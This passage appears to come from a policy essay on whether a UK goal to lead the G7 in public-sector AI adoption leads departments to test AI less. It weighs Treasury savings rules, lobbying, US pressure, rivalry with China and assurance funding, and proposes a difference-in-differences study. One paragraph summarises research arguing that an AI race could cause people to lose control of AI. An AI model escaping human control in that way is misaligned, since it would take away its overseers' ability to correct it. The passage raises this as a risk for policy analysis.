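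The Treasury also wanted investment cases to show a "cashable" return within three years, according to *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) by the campaign group Connected by Data. A return is cashable if it raises income or cuts costs, so a faster or fairer service doesn't count by itself.

A rule like this can lead a department to drop a trial even when no foreign country is involved. Suppose a program costs £20 million, takes a year to build and then saves £1 million a month. Within three years of the start it saves £24 million, a gain of £4 million. A six-month trial before launch would cut those savings to £18 million. The project would then appear to lose £2 million, even though it would go on saving money long afterwards, so the easiest way to get it approved would be to drop the trial.

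The rule can also improve evidence, because a department must know what the old process cost to show that its costs have fallen. But that comparison covers only money, and a welfare program can save a great deal by refusing people who qualify.

The pressure to save money has also continued since the ministers who set the G7 goal left office. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the new finance minister, Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI as part of a "digital overhaul" meant to reduce spending. If British testing becomes less thorough in 2027, Treasury pressure to cut spending will be a likelier cause than the G7 goal.

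### Suppliers and Washington

Lobbying by suppliers probably helped to change French policy. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, had been France's minister for digital affairs and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party. In 2023 he warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. Kraus thinks Mistral makes France's change of mind easier to understand. The role of lobbying is a reasonable inference from timing and connections.

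Lobbying and rivalry are hard to separate because companies cite rivalry when they lobby. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri notes. O's argument to Paris was that Europe might lose its own champion. Companies pick whichever rival worries their listeners, so a minister who cites a foreign competitor may be repeating a supplier's argument. There is less evidence that lobbying shortens trials. British ministers have signed several agreements with AI companies, which shows that the companies have access to government but not that any department tested less as a result.

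Pressure from the US government better explains changes in rules. Kraus considers it the main cause of the retreat from safety in international AI policy up to August 2025. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology. The same month, Trump ordered plans for tariffs and other measures against foreign governments whose digital taxes or rules harmed American companies. His administration also lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect.

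Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. It then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. This matters for public services, where bias is one of the main things to test for. However, the institute had never been responsible for checking a welfare office's software.

Some policy changes that look like the result of American influence began before Trump's election. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI in the first half of 2025, but France had started to question it well before the election.

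It is debatable whether American pressure counts as competition among allies. A government that drops a rule to avoid a tariff isn't trying to overtake the United States, and it would do the same if it had no interest in adopting AI first. Alliance does make the pressure more effective, since Britain depends on American trade, defence and AI models in a way it doesn't depend on China's. But the pressure didn't stop the Commission from opening inquiries into American AI companies in 2026, or Britain from seeking powers to inspect them. The US government has also shown no interest in how a British council tests its planning software, so this explanation is relevant to the fourth step of the causal claim, that regulators relax, but hardly to the fifth, that public buyers test less.

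### China and better AI

Fear of China explains more about American policy than about European purchases. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". This fear can still affect European governments that don't share it. If Washington resists foreign rules because it wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, a British minister who softens a rule to please Washington is responding indirectly to China.

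This chain of influence hardly affected the British benefits offices and police forces that used poorly tested tools to catch fraud and find suspects. Fear of China is a plausible cause of haste mainly in defence, where NATO's plan explicitly describes a race to adopt technology.

Improvements in AI are harder to dismiss as a cause, because they affect every country at once and make staff want the tools. That is enough to explain why some doctors and civil servants used note-takers and chatbots without approval, including in administrations that had no first-mover goal.

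Rapid improvement also makes long trials less useful. If a supplier replaces its model every four months, a department that finishes a six-month trial has results for a version it can no longer buy. Departments could respond carefully, by repeating short tests after each update, or carelessly, by no longer testing. Long trials would become rarer in either case, so their decline alone would not show that departments had become less cautious.

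Better AI may even have led governments to set first-mover goals, since few politicians would promise to lead the G7 in using a technology that didn't work. Haste and first-mover goals could therefore rise together in one country after another without either causing the other.

### Whether adoption goals buy caution

British and European officials often argue that a government that wants fast adoption has to pay for testing, because people won't use AI they don't trust. This is the reverse of the worry that a race makes governments less cautious.

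The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that assurance (independent checks) increases adoption because firms that see the results can invest with more confidence. When the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in January 2026, Narayan said that in the long term it would "help speed up the adoption of AI", according to NPL. The European Commission made much the same argument in its 2020 white paper on AI, which treated a lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use. Article 1 of the AI Act also lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among the law's purposes.

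The argument is strongest where people can refuse. A patient can ask a doctor to turn off a note-taking tool, and a small firm can keep its old accounting software. But someone who claims a benefit can't choose a department with a better fraud model. Distrust does little to slow adoption in benefits, so a government that tests only to win trust will test least where a mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent. People can also trust a tool too easily. Most civil servants in the Copilot trials liked it, including in the department that found no robust gain in productivity.

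The timing counts against adoption goals as a cause of caution, as well as of haste. The Commission's white paper came six years before Britain's G7 goal, and the British roadmap and its £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI date from September 2025, four months before the goal. The clearest candidates for cautious measures prompted by the goal are in the accompanying June 2026 package. The UK government included some help with assurance in a £100 million scheme to match British firms with British AI, and launched a group to write guidance for assurance providers.

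The sums seem to show where the government's priorities lie. It put £11 million into the assurance fund and more than £200 million into the adoption package, or about £18 for adoption for every £1 for assurance. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| Money for testing and security | Money for adoption or AI in general | The first as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance fund: £11 million | June 2026 package: just over £200 million | About 5% |
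| AI Security Institute: £240 million over four years | Whole action plan, including the institute: £2 billion | 12% |
| Both of these plus an extra £120 million for the institute: £371 million | June 2026 package: just over £200 million | About 185% |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports the £2 billion, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports the extra £120 million. The institute's basic budget is not growing. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year to maintain the institute's current work, slightly less than the £66 million the institute received in 2025–26.

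The last row of the table makes the government look better than it should, because the institute's money doesn't pay for departments' own tests. The first row makes it look worse than it should, because the package contains some money for assurance, and departments may pay for trials from project budgets that appear in neither figure. The figures may also cover different periods.

The fund may also pay for less than its name suggests. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, records a four-year award of £10.5 million before tax to the National Physical Laboratory, made without competition. The laboratory calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund. If the fund pays for the whole contract, almost nothing is left for other applicants. The laboratory will develop ways to test AI and must produce at least three pieces of research a year, but it has no duty to test what ministries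 buy.

Even exact figures wouldn't show whether ministers paid for enough testing, because testing should cost less than adoption. Suppose 40 firms each spend £50,000 on the same tool, or £2 million in all. Another 5% of that would pay for one thorough test costing £100,000, which all 40 could use. If each firm buys a different tool, 5% leaves £2,500 per tool, enough for perhaps a few days' work. The ratio does suggest that ministers cared more about spreading AI than about checking it.

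The quality of the checking is also uncertain. According to the roadmap, customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. It also cites a finding that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms' income depends on AI adoption, since the government expects their market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 only if barriers to adoption fall. The OECD's database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), lists the fund as support for spreading AI among firms. Firms that need their clients to keep buying AI have a reason to be lenient when they check it, like the notified bodies whose fees come from manufacturers.

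### Arguments for haste against China and among friends

Researchers have written far more about the race between the United States and China than about competition among allies. In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that a real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. They also argued that talking about a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes cooperation harder and may start one.

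Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how such talk becomes an argument against rules, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The argument rests on the assumptions that a technological lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that a faster country is safer. He thinks the idea survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories.

The stakes make the third assumption persuasive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. Anyone who believes this will find almost any safety rule hard to justify. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing is the greater danger, because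 the country that starts the race may lose it, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI. They also doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), so the United States could provoke China into racing by trying to get there first.

Among allies, the first two assumptions still hold but the third changes. Ministers in London promise investment and growth, which is closer to what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over many tasks without giving one country power over the rest. Britain can come fourth in the G7 and try again the next year. The race among allies is also milder in that a critic can answer a minister's case for speed by comparing costs and benefits, and nobody can accuse the critic of helping an enemy.

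The argument for haste is weaker among allies, but the lower stakes also attract less scrutiny and less opposition. Fear of superintelligence has produced summits, safety institutes and a large literature, while a council that skips a trial of its housing software may never be asked why.

Allies can also coordinate more easily, so even those that compete as fiercely as enemies might still test properly by sharing the work. Suppose seven health ministries each plan a £1.4 million trial of the same scan-reading program, at a total cost of £9.8 million. If they share one trial and each spends another £200,000 checking the program on its own patients and equipment, the total falls to £2.8 million. Sharing makes testing less of a handicap for a country in a hurry, but a mistake in the shared trial could mislead all seven ministries.

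So far the G7 has used this advantage mainly to go faster. The Government of Canada's *G7 AI Challenge* (2026) lists what members have done to speed up AI adoption in the public sector, including a directory of AI tools from G7 governments and the EU, and a roadmap for reusing one organisation's tool in others. Including each tool's error rates and failed trials in the directory would help cautious buyers, because a list of tools alone could lead seven countries to adopt the same untested system.

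Agreement on minimum standards is at an earlier stage. Burnham wants the G20, a larger group that includes China and Russia, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation of risks, and beneficial uses. Governments evidently don't have to be allies to negotiate standards, though allies may find it easier to trust one another's test results. The compact is mostly about developers of advanced AI, so it may do little for public buyers.

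Coordination can also become a reason to wait. A parliamentary human rights committee called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come first, and he has no timetable for the law. Standards also need inspectors. Narayan gave the example of the 1830s, when British laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament then created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

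The evidence that allies can coordinate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they feel less pressure to win. If coordination accounts for most of the difference, a race among allies is safer only while they share results and enforce standards.

### A study that could isolate the effect

Researchers could test the causal claim by comparing countries that have a ranking goal with countries that don't, before and after the goal appears. For each of the 31 countries in the EU or the G7, they would list the AI systems that public bodies put into use in a given period and count how many had a published evaluation before launch. They should count only systems that can affect someone's income, health or liberty, and leave out tools such as email assistants, because otherwise a country that bought many harmless tools would seem to have become careless.

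Suppose the country with a goal launched 100 such systems in the two years before setting it and published evaluations of 40. In the two years after, it launched 150 and published evaluations of 45. The share with published evaluations fell from 40% to 30%, although the number rose. In similar countries without a goal, the share fell from 35% to 30%. The goal can therefore account for at most about five points of the ten-point drop, or seven or eight systems. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

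The comparison removes causes that affect all the countries equally, such as better AI or shared budget trouble. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that borrowing costs in every G7 country have risen to levels not seen for decades, or close to them. But a shock can hit one country harder than others. British departments also have their own savings targets, and American pressure falls more heavily on the EU than on Japan, so the researchers would have to measure these separately. They should also check that the countries' testing followed similar trends before the goal was announced, because governments that announce such goals may already have been in more of a hurry than others.

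One weakness of the measure is that it relies on published evaluations. Britain made its departments publish more records of their algorithms shortly before it set the G7 goal, so the number of published evaluations could rise even if testing got worse. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking auditors for confidential results from a random sample of systems. They should also have people score each evaluation on the four-question test without knowing its country or date, since a supplier's brochure and a controlled trial would otherwise count the same.

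Finding the data would take work. The OECD's policy database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations and could help date the goals, but its entries need checking. The entry for the British assurance fund lists 2023 as the starting year but September 2025 as the date the government announced the fund. The G7 directory and the national registers could supply lists of systems, though none is complete.

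The small number of goals is a bigger problem. If Britain were the only G7 country with a ranking goal, there would still be a one in seven chance of its testing falling the most by coincidence. Comparing all 31 countries would reduce that chance to about 3%, but many of them differ greatly from Britain. The British goal may also have mattered for only about six months, between Kendall's announcement and the change of government in July 2026. Most systems that went live in those months would have gone through any testing before the goal existed.

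A fall in testing after a ranking goal was set would also not show that competition among allies caused it. To show that, researchers would need to compare goals measured against allies with goals measured against the whole world, against adversaries or against nobody. There are too few of each for statistics alone, so researchers should also collect trial plans and record each trial that a public body shortened or cancelled, with the reason officials gave at the time. If 50 bodies had shortened trials, and 30 cited savings in their memos, 15 cited a supplier's new version and none cited another country's progress, competition among allies would be a poor explanation. Officials might leave an embarrassing reason out of a memo, but few would be embarrassed to write that their minister wanted to overtake an ally.
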